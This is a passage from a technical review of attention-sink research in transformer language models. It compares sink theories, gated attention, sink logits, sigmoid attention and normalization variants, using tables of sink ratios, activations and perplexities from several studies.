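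In a real model, Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed two clusters, depending on which sink the token attended to. Similar clusters appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. The tags, or something correlated with them, evidently survive many layers, but the clusters are not evidence that later layers use them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three methods that compress the model by 50%. One of them, OATS, explicitly preserves simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices. They consider these patterns the source of sinks. On MMLU questions without worked examples, the three compressed models performed similarly. With up to five examples in the prompt, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tags help a model keep the examples separate. However, the three methods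 change the weights in many other ways, any of which could affect learning from examples.

Zhang and colleagues think their account is compatible with the no-op argument. They expect the first token to act as an off switch or a constant bias, and only the sinks after it to act as tags. Their revised paper, *Attention Sinks* (2025), likewise distinguishes the first token, which is a sink in every prompt, from punctuation, which is a sink only in some.

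*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that there is more than one kind of sink. It examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. An explanation of the first-token sink may not apply to these.

### Sinks as reference points

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that sinks are not architectural artifacts at all. They propose that tokens need fixed points from which to establish their positions relative to one another, much as a map needs an origin, and that sinks provide these points. They distinguish three arrangements:

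- Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models have a single reference point at the first token.
- Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, such as commas.
- BERT and the similar XLM-RoBERTa have one at each end.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute these differences to how the models encode position. In Llama-style models, rotation leaves the first token's key unchanged, which they say gives that token an advantage. But if $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, then

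$$(R_i\,q)\cdot(R_j\,k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k),$$

so the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens, and no position is special. Kiya and colleagues also found that giving the first key the rotation of a later position hardly weakened strong sinks.

The evidence for several reference points in Qwen2.5 is thin. In sentences of 6 to 50 tokens, Ruscio and colleagues found an average of 1.23 reference tokens in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 1.00 in Llama 3.2 3B. They also counted the heads that specialize in one kind of token. The Llama model had 120, all specializing in the beginning-of-text marker, while Qwen had only 7, mostly specializing in commas. Qwen models normally have no such marker, so this count may miss heads that attend to whatever word comes first. Kiya and colleagues found strong first-token sinks in the closely related Qwen2 7B.

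Most of the other measurements describe how concentrated attention is and how this changes across layers. They show that models differ, but a model that used sinks only to switch heads off would also have concentrated attention. Ruscio and colleagues call reference points the optimal solution to a geometric problem, but they do not derive sinks by solving a stated optimization problem.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

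The theories differ most clearly in what they predict about the sink's value vectors. Setting these vectors to zero while keeping the attention weights should do little harm if sinks only switch heads off or limit mixing, but a lot if they supply tags or reference points. The first token's short value vectors in Llama 3 8B favour the first possibility for that token. Harm alone would not establish the second, since trained models also rely on constants that carry no information. A sharper test of tagging would swap the value vectors of two later sinks in the same text. If later layers use the tags, the swap should make them treat each sink's group of tokens as the other's.

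Neither the no-op argument nor over-mixing fully explains sinks. Ran-Milo's single head developed a sink in a one-layer model, where repeated mixing can't occur. Barbero and colleagues' models trained on 128-token texts developed essentially no sinks, although they must also have had heads with nothing useful to add at some positions. Small unwanted outputs may have done little harm in these models, or other heads may have cancelled them. Longer texts may make such outputs more harmful and harder to cancel. One could test this by training models on texts of different lengths and measuring how often their heads need to output almost nothing and how many heads have sinks.

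The accounts also differ on what should happen if a head can output zero without a sink, for example because a learned gate scales its output. Under the no-op argument, first-token sinks should disappear. They should also disappear if they serve to limit mixing, but the gates should then close more often in deeper models and on longer texts. A gate provides neither a tag nor a reference point, so if models need these, sinks should persist or performance should get worse.

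## Retraining with a different attention mechanism

Heads may use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output almost nothing. If so, a model trained from scratch with an attention mechanism that provides another way should not develop sinks. Several groups have tested this by training matched models that differ in one part of the attention mechanism. Unlike an ablation, retraining lets all the other weights adjust to the change.

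### Adding a term to the softmax

Let $s_{t,j} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ be the score between tokens $t$ and $j$. The simplest alternative, which Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, traces to a 2023 proposal by Miller, adds one to the softmax denominator:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(s_{t,i})}.$$

The weights now add up to less than one, and the missing share goes to no token. If ten tokens all have a score of −5, together they get only 6.3% of the attention. But 999 tokens with a score of 0 still get 99.9%, so a head has to learn strongly negative scores to switch itself off.

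A learned sink logit makes this easier by replacing the 1 in the softmax denominator with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is a trained number for each head. With $b = 10$, the 999 tokens get 4.3% of the attention in total, as in the earlier example of an ordinary sink with a score of 10 and a value vector of zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this design.

Explicit attention biases, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, give each head a trained key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token:

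$$o_t = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})\,v' + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(s_{t,j})\,v_j}{\exp(q_t \cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(s_{t,j})}.$$

A sink logit is the special case in which $v'$ is zero and the extra score is the same for every query.

To test which part of this design matters, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens. The table gives the share of heads with a sink on the added element and on the first token of the text.

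| Added element | Sink on added element | Sink on first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Trained token at the start of every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Key and value biases | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key bias with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

Adding a key that contributes nothing to the output is enough to draw attention away from the first token. Adding a value bias without a key makes almost no difference. The sink moves to the added key instead of disappearing, and four times as many attention heads use this artificial sink as use the natural one.

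The researchers then fixed the value attached to the key bias at different lengths. With a length of 1, 70.03% of heads still had their sink on the bias. The share fell to 44.43% with a length of 5 and to 1.51% with a length of 20, when 25.88% of heads had their sink on the first token again. This is good evidence that a useful sink has to add little to the output, because only the amount the artificial sink added was changed.

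Models with key biases also had no massive activations, whether or not the bias came with a trained value. The model with a trained starting token had them on that token. A token has to pass through the layers to produce a suitable key, while a bias supplies the key directly.

### Attention weights without a fixed total

Sigmoid attention drops the sum-to-one constraint altogether. Each weight depends only on its own score:

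$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \sigma(s_{t,j})\,v_j, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In sigmoid attention without normalization, a head can output almost nothing by giving every token a strongly negative score. Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 0.44% in a model of this kind, dividing each weight by the total only for the measurement. Its validation loss was 3.70. When they made the division part of the model, so that the sigmoid weights added up to one, the sink ratio rose to 30.24% and the loss was 3.74. Because both models use sigmoid, this comparison isolates normalization as the cause much better than comparing sigmoid with softmax would.

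The result also held for models with 1 billion parameters. The sink ratio was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with unnormalized sigmoid attention, and the sigmoid model had no massive activations. Its loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for the softmax model.

However, softmax alone is not sufficient for a sink. In the 60-million-parameter models, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps of a million tokens each, and they did not appear when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on much less text. Small attention windows also prevented them. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio from 15.20% to 41.08%, but very strong decay ruined the model and removed the sink. Neither the type of position encoding nor a switch from pre-norm to post-norm affected whether sinks appeared.

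The sink doesn't have to be at the first position either. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that position. Evidently, the sink forms during training at whichever position is convenient, which is the first with the usual training data.

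### Gated attention

Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output by a learned factor. The main evidence comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study by the Qwen team at Alibaba, which later adopted the design in released models. If $x_t$ is the normalized residual stream at the current token and $W_g$ is a trained matrix, the gated output is

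$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_g\,x_t).$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The gate can have one factor for each of the head's 128 dimensions or a single factor for the whole head. Because the gate depends on $x_t$, it can be nearly closed at one token and open at the next.

The researchers compared more than 30 variants. Most had 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. They tried the gate in five places. Gating the queries, the keys or the final output of the attention block lowered perplexity by less than 0.05 from the baseline of 6.026. Gating the values lowered it to 5.820, and gating the output of each head lowered it to 5.761. Gating the head outputs added 201 million parameters, but using the same number of parameters for extra query heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. A gate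 with one factor per head added just 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

The next table shows the effect on sinks. The gate score is the average factor. The attention figures are averaged over all heads and layers, so they are not sink ratios. The activation figures are the largest value in each layer's residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Gate score | Attention to first token | Mean largest activation | Perplexity |
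|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one factor per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, same factors for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, fixed factors | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head output, factors limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

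In one layer of the baseline, the first token received 83% of the attention, and the best gate reduced this to 4%. Much of the sink remains unless the gate depends on the current token, acts on each head separately and can close. In the table, the shared gate and the value gate each cut attention to the first token by about a third, although Qiu and colleagues write that these gates do not reduce it.

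The value gate lowers the largest activations nearly as much as the best gate does, but the first token still gets 29.7% of the attention, so a sink can persist even when massive activations shrink.

A gate can improve predictions without removing the sink. Limiting the gate to factors between 0.5 and 1 leaves the sink almost unchanged and still lowers perplexity by 0.126. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, the value matrix and the output matrix act in succession, so together they form a single low-rank linear map. A gate between them makes the combination more expressive. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which adds a nonlinearity but almost no parameters, also lowers perplexity, to 5.847.

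Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 9.195 without a gate and 7.325 with one. In a longer run at the same learning rate, the ungated model failed to train. With settings tuned for the baseline, the advantage was much smaller. After 3.5 trillion tokens, a 28-layer model with the same number of parameters reached a perplexity of 6.180 without a gate and 6.130 with one.

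Gating helped most when Qiu and colleagues extended the context of trained models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encoding. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the gated model scored 58.82 at the new length and the baseline scored 31.65. Before the extension, they had scored 79.77 and 79.50 at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did no visible harm within the trained length. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that a sink can't adapt when the position encoding changes without retraining.

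### Input-dependent and fixed gates at 7 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the gating experiment in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and varied the gate's input. They report the sink ratio and the largest activation. The ungated model has a perplexity of 10.1.

| Gate depends on | Factors | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
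| Current residual stream | One per dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current residual stream | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current residual stream | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position of the token | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
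| Embedding of the token | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Two studies with different data and architectures found nearly the same pattern. Input-dependent gates that are separate for each head remove most of the sink, a gate shared by all heads removes about a third of it, and a fixed gate removes little. Because the studies measure sinks differently, their agreement matters more than any single number.

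The paper on the 7-billion-parameter study gives a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion, so the actual amount of training is uncertain. Every variant presumably had the same budget, so comparisons between them should still be fair, but they may apply to an earlier stage of training than the paper claims.

### How a sink acts as a gate

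These results make sense if an ordinary sink already does the job of an input-dependent gate. Suppose the first token is a sink with a value vector near zero, and let $R_t = \sum_{j=2}^{t} \exp(s_{t,j})$ be the total for all other tokens. The head's output is then

$$o_t \approx \frac{R_t}{e^{s_{t,1}} + R_t}\,\hat{o}_t = \sigma(\log R_t - s_{t,1})\,\hat{o}_t,$$

where $\hat{o}_t$ is what the head would output if the first token were missing. The sink multiplies this output by a sigmoid, which is the same operation as a gate with one factor per head. In the earlier example of a sink with a score of 10, $\log R_t$ is 6.9 and the factor is the same 4.3%. It rises to 99.3% once a relevant token appears.

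The sink's score depends on the current query, so the factor by which it scales a head's output varies across tokens and heads. A fixed gate can't replace the sink, because it shrinks the output by the same amount whether or not the context contains anything relevant to the head. A gate shared by all heads can't close one head while leaving another open. A gate computed only from the current token's embedding can't use the context. The embedding may be enough for some heads, which would explain why this gate removes part of the sink.

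A sink logit fits the same formula, with the factor $\sigma(\log Z_t - b)$. Here $Z_t$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores over all tokens, and $b$ is a trained number that is the same for every query. Because $Z_t$ depends on the query, the head's output can still fall close to zero when every score is low.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model stops using this implicit gate once it has an explicit one. The evidence is strong for first-token sinks, but it doesn't settle whether heads need the gate for staying idle or for limiting mixing between tokens. It does count against the theory that sinks are reference points, because models with an explicit gate predict text as well as those without one.

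### Head size and context length

The same study varied the number of dimensions per head in two series of models. In one, every model had 32 heads, so smaller heads also reduced total attention capacity. In the other, models with smaller heads had more of them, which kept the total at 4,096 dimensions.

| Dimensions per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed total | Perplexity, fixed total |
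|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |

Sun and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that a sink works only if queries match its key much better than they match other keys, and that a head with more dimensions has more room to separate the sink's key from the others. Both series support this, but total capacity also matters. With 16 dimensions per head, the sink ratio is three times as high with 256 heads as with 32. The models with the weakest sinks also predict text worst, and in the study's tests of learning rates and other settings, poorly trained models tend to have weaker sinks. Part of the trend may therefore reflect worse training rather than a lack of room.

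Gu and colleagues, by contrast, report that head design does not affect whether sinks emerge. The two findings are compatible if head size mainly affects how many heads develop a sink. Even with only 8 dimensions per head, some heads had a sink.

In another experiment, the researchers sometimes left the early positions out of the training loss. Normally the model learns to predict every token in a text, including those near the start that have little context.

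| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The researchers conclude that sinks arise mainly from training on short contexts, where they help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant ones. A simpler explanation is that a head with a thousand tokens in its context can produce a small output by spreading its attention evenly, as the section on theory explained. A head near the start of a text has too few tokens to do this, so a model that never has to predict tokens there has less need for a sink.

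However, the paper reports computing all sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens, and the last three models in the table were never trained on predictions at those positions. Their low ratios may therefore be weak evidence of how they behave on long texts. Their largest activations are up to ten times the normal model's, which also suggests that something unusual still happens at a few tokens. Settling this would require measuring attention to the first token at the positions the models were trained on.

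The conclusion also fits poorly with the results of Barbero and colleagues, whose models developed essentially no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens and strong ones when trained on longer texts. Those models were much smaller, and the shortest range in the 7-billion-parameter study was 256 tokens, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but short contexts alone can't be the cause.

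### Gated models that kept their sinks

Two studies seem to challenge the finding that gates remove sinks. Wang trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters, with three random seeds for each design, and tested models with only a gate at sizes up to 124 million. The first-position sink remained in them. But these gates act on the values, not on the head's output. Each one computes a factor $g_j$ from the value vector $v_j$ alone:

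$$\sum_{j} A_{t,j}\,g_j\,v_j = Z_t \sum_j \tilde{A}_{t,j}\,v_j, \qquad Z_t = \sum_j A_{t,j}\,g_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{t,j} = \frac{A_{t,j}\,g_j}{Z_t}.$$

The gate therefore both shrinks a head's output and changes how much each token contributes to it. If a head gives half its attention to a token with a factor of 0.2 and half to one with a factor of 0.8, its output shrinks to half, and the second token now supplies 80% of it. But a token's factor is the same for every query that reads it, so the gate can't let one query read a token while blocking another. A head that needs to make this distinction still needs a sink.

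This is not a failed replication, because the value gate in the 15-billion-parameter experiment also left a large sink, and Wang found that mechanisms controlled by the query do remove it. The gate's placement explains the difference without any need to invoke scale.

Value gates still lowered the loss slightly at 124 million parameters, by 0.006 to 0.009 nats, compared with 0.005 for a sink logit. Using both worked slightly better than using either alone. Wang argues that the gates filter irrelevant content out of the values, and that this benefit grows with model size until it equals the sink logit's benefit at 350 million parameters. The comparison at 350 million is uncertain, because the sink logit's gain there is 0.010 nats with a standard error of 0.008.

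The other apparent exception did use a gate on the output. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters on an artificial retrieval task. Average attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% without the gate to 26.1% with it. The three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

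The small models' gates had hardly learned to close, with an average factor of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. When the larger model's gate was restricted to factors above 0.5, the average was 0.653 and the sink also remained. The small models trained for 1,500 steps, each on 16 sequences of 96 tokens, or about 2.3 million tokens in all. A longer run at the same size would show whether the gates eventually close, but this run is very weak evidence against two large studies that agree.

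In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model with two different objectives. When it had to predict only the answer at the end of each sequence, attention to the first token was 4.9%, with almost no variation between seeds. When it also had to predict all the other tokens, half of which were random, attention to the first token was 31.6%. Retrieval accuracy was about the same. They say that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not, which goes too far, since both models used softmax. But the result fits the idea that heads form sinks when they must produce an output at many positions where nothing in the text helps.

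### A spectral account of the gate

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined what a gate does to the part of the attention output that comes from the sink. Let $Y$ be the grid of a head's outputs, with one row per token and $d$ columns. The matrix $YY^{\top}/d$ shows how similar the outputs at different tokens are. If the value vectors are independent and each entry has variance $\sigma_V^2$, its expected value is

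$$\sigma_V^2 \sum_j a_j a_j^{\top},$$

where $a_j$ lists the attention that every token gives to token $j$. An ordinary token has a short list with a few sizeable entries. A sink has a large entry for nearly every token, so its term dominates the sum and appears as one eigenvalue far above the rest, a spectral spike.

Random-matrix theory gives a threshold for such a spike. If its strength is $a^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it stands out from the noise only if

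$$a^2 > \sigma^2 \sqrt{n/d},$$

with $n$ for the number of tokens. A gate multiplies the strength by some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and can push it below the threshold. In the idealized case that Kim and colleagues solve exactly, the gate deletes some tokens' outputs and leaves the others alone. Take 512 tokens, 128 dimensions, a noise variance of 1 and a spike of strength 3 spread evenly over the tokens. The threshold is 2, so the spike is visible. If the gate keeps only 128 tokens, the strength falls to 0.75 and the threshold to 1, and the spike disappears into the noise.

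A trained gate also shrinks the noise, so the exact result does not apply to it. The researchers measured the outputs of a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters before and after the gate. When they put all dimensions on the same scale, the directions most closely aligned with sinks kept 74.0% of their strength and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Without that rescaling, the two groups kept 4.7% and 4.4%. The gate therefore mostly shrinks all directions alike, and the extra shrinking of sink directions shows only after rescaling.

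The gate also changes training. The gradient for the sink's value vector, which tells training how to adjust it, adds up contributions from every later token:

$$\nabla_{v_1} L = \sum_{t} A_{t,1}\,\big(\sigma(W_g\,x_t) \odot \delta_t\big),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output of token $t$. If 100 tokens each give the sink half of their attention and their gradients agree, the total is 50 times a single gradient. A gate at 0.1 reduces it to 5 times. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and Yao (2026), who suggest that massive activations develop in response to this concentrated gradient.

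To check this, they trained two models with the architecture of Pythia-410M, one with a gate and one without. The gradient at the first token's value was 25.4 times the average for other tokens in the ungated model and 5.7 times in the gated one. With the gate, the largest activation was 67 instead of 320, and average attention to the first token was 1.3% instead of 8.4%. All three differences are consistent with the proposal that the sink causes the large gradient, which in turn causes the massive activation, but they would also appear together if the gate made the sink unnecessary. The gradient formula takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a gated model stops attending to the first token.

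## Retraining with different normalization and optimizers

Gated attention and sink logits tend to weaken sinks and massive activations together, so experiments with them can't easily show whether one depends on the other. Changing the normalization can weaken one without the other. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained variants of their 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, changing only the normalization.

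### Sinks without massive activations

Sandwich normalization applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\big).$$

An ordinary pre-norm block can add a value of any size to a dimension. A sandwich block also normalizes its output, so with 4,096 dimensions and a gain of 1, it can add at most 64 to any dimension. A variant keeps the output normalization but, on the input side, normalizes only the queries and keys.

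Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each dimension separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h_i) = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha h_i) + \beta_i,$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are trained numbers.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, only queries and keys normalized on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
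| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation falls by a factor of 7 to 40, while the sink ratio stays nearly the same or rises. A model can therefore have strong sinks without massive activations, and in this experiment it predicts text just as well.

The Dynamic Tanh result is the most informative because it rules out one mechanism for this model. Sun and colleagues had traced that mechanism in trained Llama models, where giant entries and RMSNorm together give the first token a nearly constant key. Dynamic Tanh transforms each entry separately, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ an entry of 1 becomes 0.46 before the gain, whether its neighbour is 2 or 2,000. Sun and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and found that the heads still used the first token as a stable reference point, but did not work out how.

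The sandwich result needs more caution because a value of 520 could still count as massive under the 2024 definition, depending on the median. The extra normalization also limits what each block adds but not the total. If nine blocks push the same dimension in the same direction, their sum can exceed 520 even with a gain of 1, and larger gains allow much more. This fits the steady growth with depth in Gemma 3, which also normalizes each block's output.

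Sun and colleagues infer from the query-and-key variant that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. The maximum of 92 could also be low because a giant entry in this variant would reach the value matrices and the feed-forward block at full size, which training would strongly discourage.

The same study replaced the SwiGLU feed-forward block, which produces the massive activations in Llama models. A two-layer block without a gate gave a largest activation of 3,369 and a sink ratio of 69.3%, with no change in perplexity. With a single linear layer, the largest activation was 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9%. With attention layers in place of all feed-forward blocks, the figures were 637 and 73.9%. The last two models build up their large values gradually over several layers and have worse perplexities, at 12.5 and 10.8. These results show that SwiGLU makes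 it easy to produce a huge value in one step, but sinks don't depend on it.

### Outlier-driven rescaling

In their 2026 study of residual sinks, Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team propose that a model uses a large entry to control the size of all the other entries after normalization. They call this outlier-driven rescaling.

Suppose a vector has four entries, $(x, 2, -1, 2)$, where $x$ is the outlier. The gain is 0.01 for the first entry and 1 for the rest.

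| Outlier $x$ | Root mean square | First entry after RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.016 | 0.80, −0.40, 0.80 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 0.020 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.20 |

Raising the outlier from 4 to 20 shrinks the other entries to a quarter of their previous size. The outlier contributes almost nothing to the output in either case because its gain is so small.

Qiu and colleagues prove a general bound. Let $r$ be the outlier's share of the vector's length, $|x|/\lVert h\rVert$, and suppose that its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$. Then

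$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

In the example, $r$ rises from 0.80 to 0.99 and the bound falls from 0.60 to 0.15.

Trained models do have the small gains that the argument assumes. In a 24-billion-parameter Qwen model, dimension 304 is large at every token, and its gain is as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. The small gain suppresses the output of a dimension that has a large weight in the normalization, much as a short value vector suppresses the output of an attention sink, which has a large weight in the softmax.

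The bound shows that a model can rescale this way, but not that doing so helps. If the outlier shrank the other entries by the same factor at every token, the model could learn smaller gains for those entries instead. Outliers are useful for rescaling only if the factor varies between tokens in a helpful way. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they did not investigate why training needs such rescaling.

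They tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Some models had clipping, which caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed size. Others had one of two new components. PreAffine multiplies the vector by trained numbers before normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot h).$$

The model can then make an entry large inside the normalization without storing a large value in the residual stream. GatedNorm lets the model rescale the normalized vector $y$ directly by multiplying it by factors between 0 and 1, which a small two-layer network calculates from $y$. GatedNorm adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model (the paper gives 2%).

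| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 10 or 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | Dynamic Tanh | 32 | 2.041 |
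| Gated | Dynamic Tanh followed by a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With ordinary attention, clipping at 100 makes training diverge. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs the large values. But clipping also blocks gradients, since a small change to a capped value has no effect on the output. This makes it harder for training to correct the weights that produced the value, which could contribute to the divergence whether or not the model needs large values.

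With gated attention, capping activations at 10 raises the loss by only 0.003. Large values, including the persistent ones in outlier dimensions, are evidently of little use in a model that has another way to switch heads off. PreAffine and GatedNorm lower both the loss and the largest activation, but the changes in loss are small and reported without error estimates.

A simpler version of GatedNorm gives better evidence for the rescaling account because it applies one factor to the whole vector, so it can only rescale. It reduced outlier dimensions about as much as the full version, but its loss stayed close to the baseline. The full version's improvement in loss therefore probably comes from adjusting dimensions separately, not from rescaling alone.

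Results from changing the feed-forward block also fit this account. Replacing the SiLU function in SwiGLU with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention and GatedNorm, the same replacement lowered the loss from 1.951 to 1.948. SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come partly from how easily it produces large values.

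In the 24-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79, though almost two fifths of the gain came from one mathematics test. Converting the model to 4-bit arithmetic reduced the average to 53.43 with GatedNorm, 50.89 with gated attention alone and 49.84 with PreAffine. PreAffine lost the most, probably because it moves the large values from the residual stream into the input of the normalization instead of removing them.

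### Why the Dynamic Tanh results differ

The two teams disagree about how Dynamic Tanh affects performance. Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 for the baseline. Qiu and colleagues report unstable training and a loss increase of 0.259. Their table names the ungated baseline, but 0.259 is the difference from the gated one. The increase over the ungated baseline is 0.252, which would raise a perplexity of 10.1 to about 13.0, much more than noise would explain.

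| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 28 |
| Training tokens | 100 billion stated, 10 billion by the listed settings | 120 billion |
| Peak learning rate, baseline | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Peak learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates for Dynamic Tanh, and training converged only at the lowest, 0.0005. They compared the result with a baseline trained at nearly nine times that rate. A low rate can raise the loss by itself. In the 7-billion-parameter study, cutting the baseline's rate to a quarter raised its perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, a loss increase of about 0.16. Some of the 0.252 difference may therefore come from the lower rate. Training the Qwen baseline at 0.0005 would show how much.

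Sun and colleagues used a baseline learning rate that Dynamic Tanh apparently tolerates, so their comparison would not reveal a problem at higher rates. Their pre-norm model improved to 10.0 when they doubled its learning rate, which eliminates Dynamic Tanh's small advantage. In the Qwen experiments, Dynamic Tanh with gated attention trained stably at the baseline's learning rate and worked best at 0.002, and the gap in loss fell to 0.084.

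Tuning may also matter. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 7-billion-parameter study, helped invent Dynamic Tanh and may have known how to set it up well. The study does not give the starting value of $\alpha$, which determines how soon the function flattens out.

In much smaller experiments, *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) found large effects of both data and architecture. In a GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh lowered validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens and raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. With little data, about half the inputs fell on the flat part of the tanh curve, which made it harder for the model to memorize the text. With more data, this restriction only hurt performance, and raising $\alpha$'s starting value reduced the harm.

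Both teams used far more data than Verma, so the amount of data does not readily explain their disagreement. The learning rate does not explain everything either, because Verma used 0.0003 for the small models and still found a penalty. A more relevant finding is that two of six Llama-style runs with Dynamic Tanh failed to learn. All three runs converged when Verma replaced SwiGLU's SiLU gate with a GELU one, while removing other Llama components did not help. Both teams used SwiGLU, so one successful run at 7 billion parameters is not strong evidence of stability.

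*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) calls Dynamic Tanh "fragile at depth", but the two teams' models have nearly the same number of layers. The 7-billion-parameter result still shows that a model can perform well without massive activations, while the Qwen result shows that one can't replace RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh and keep the usual training settings.

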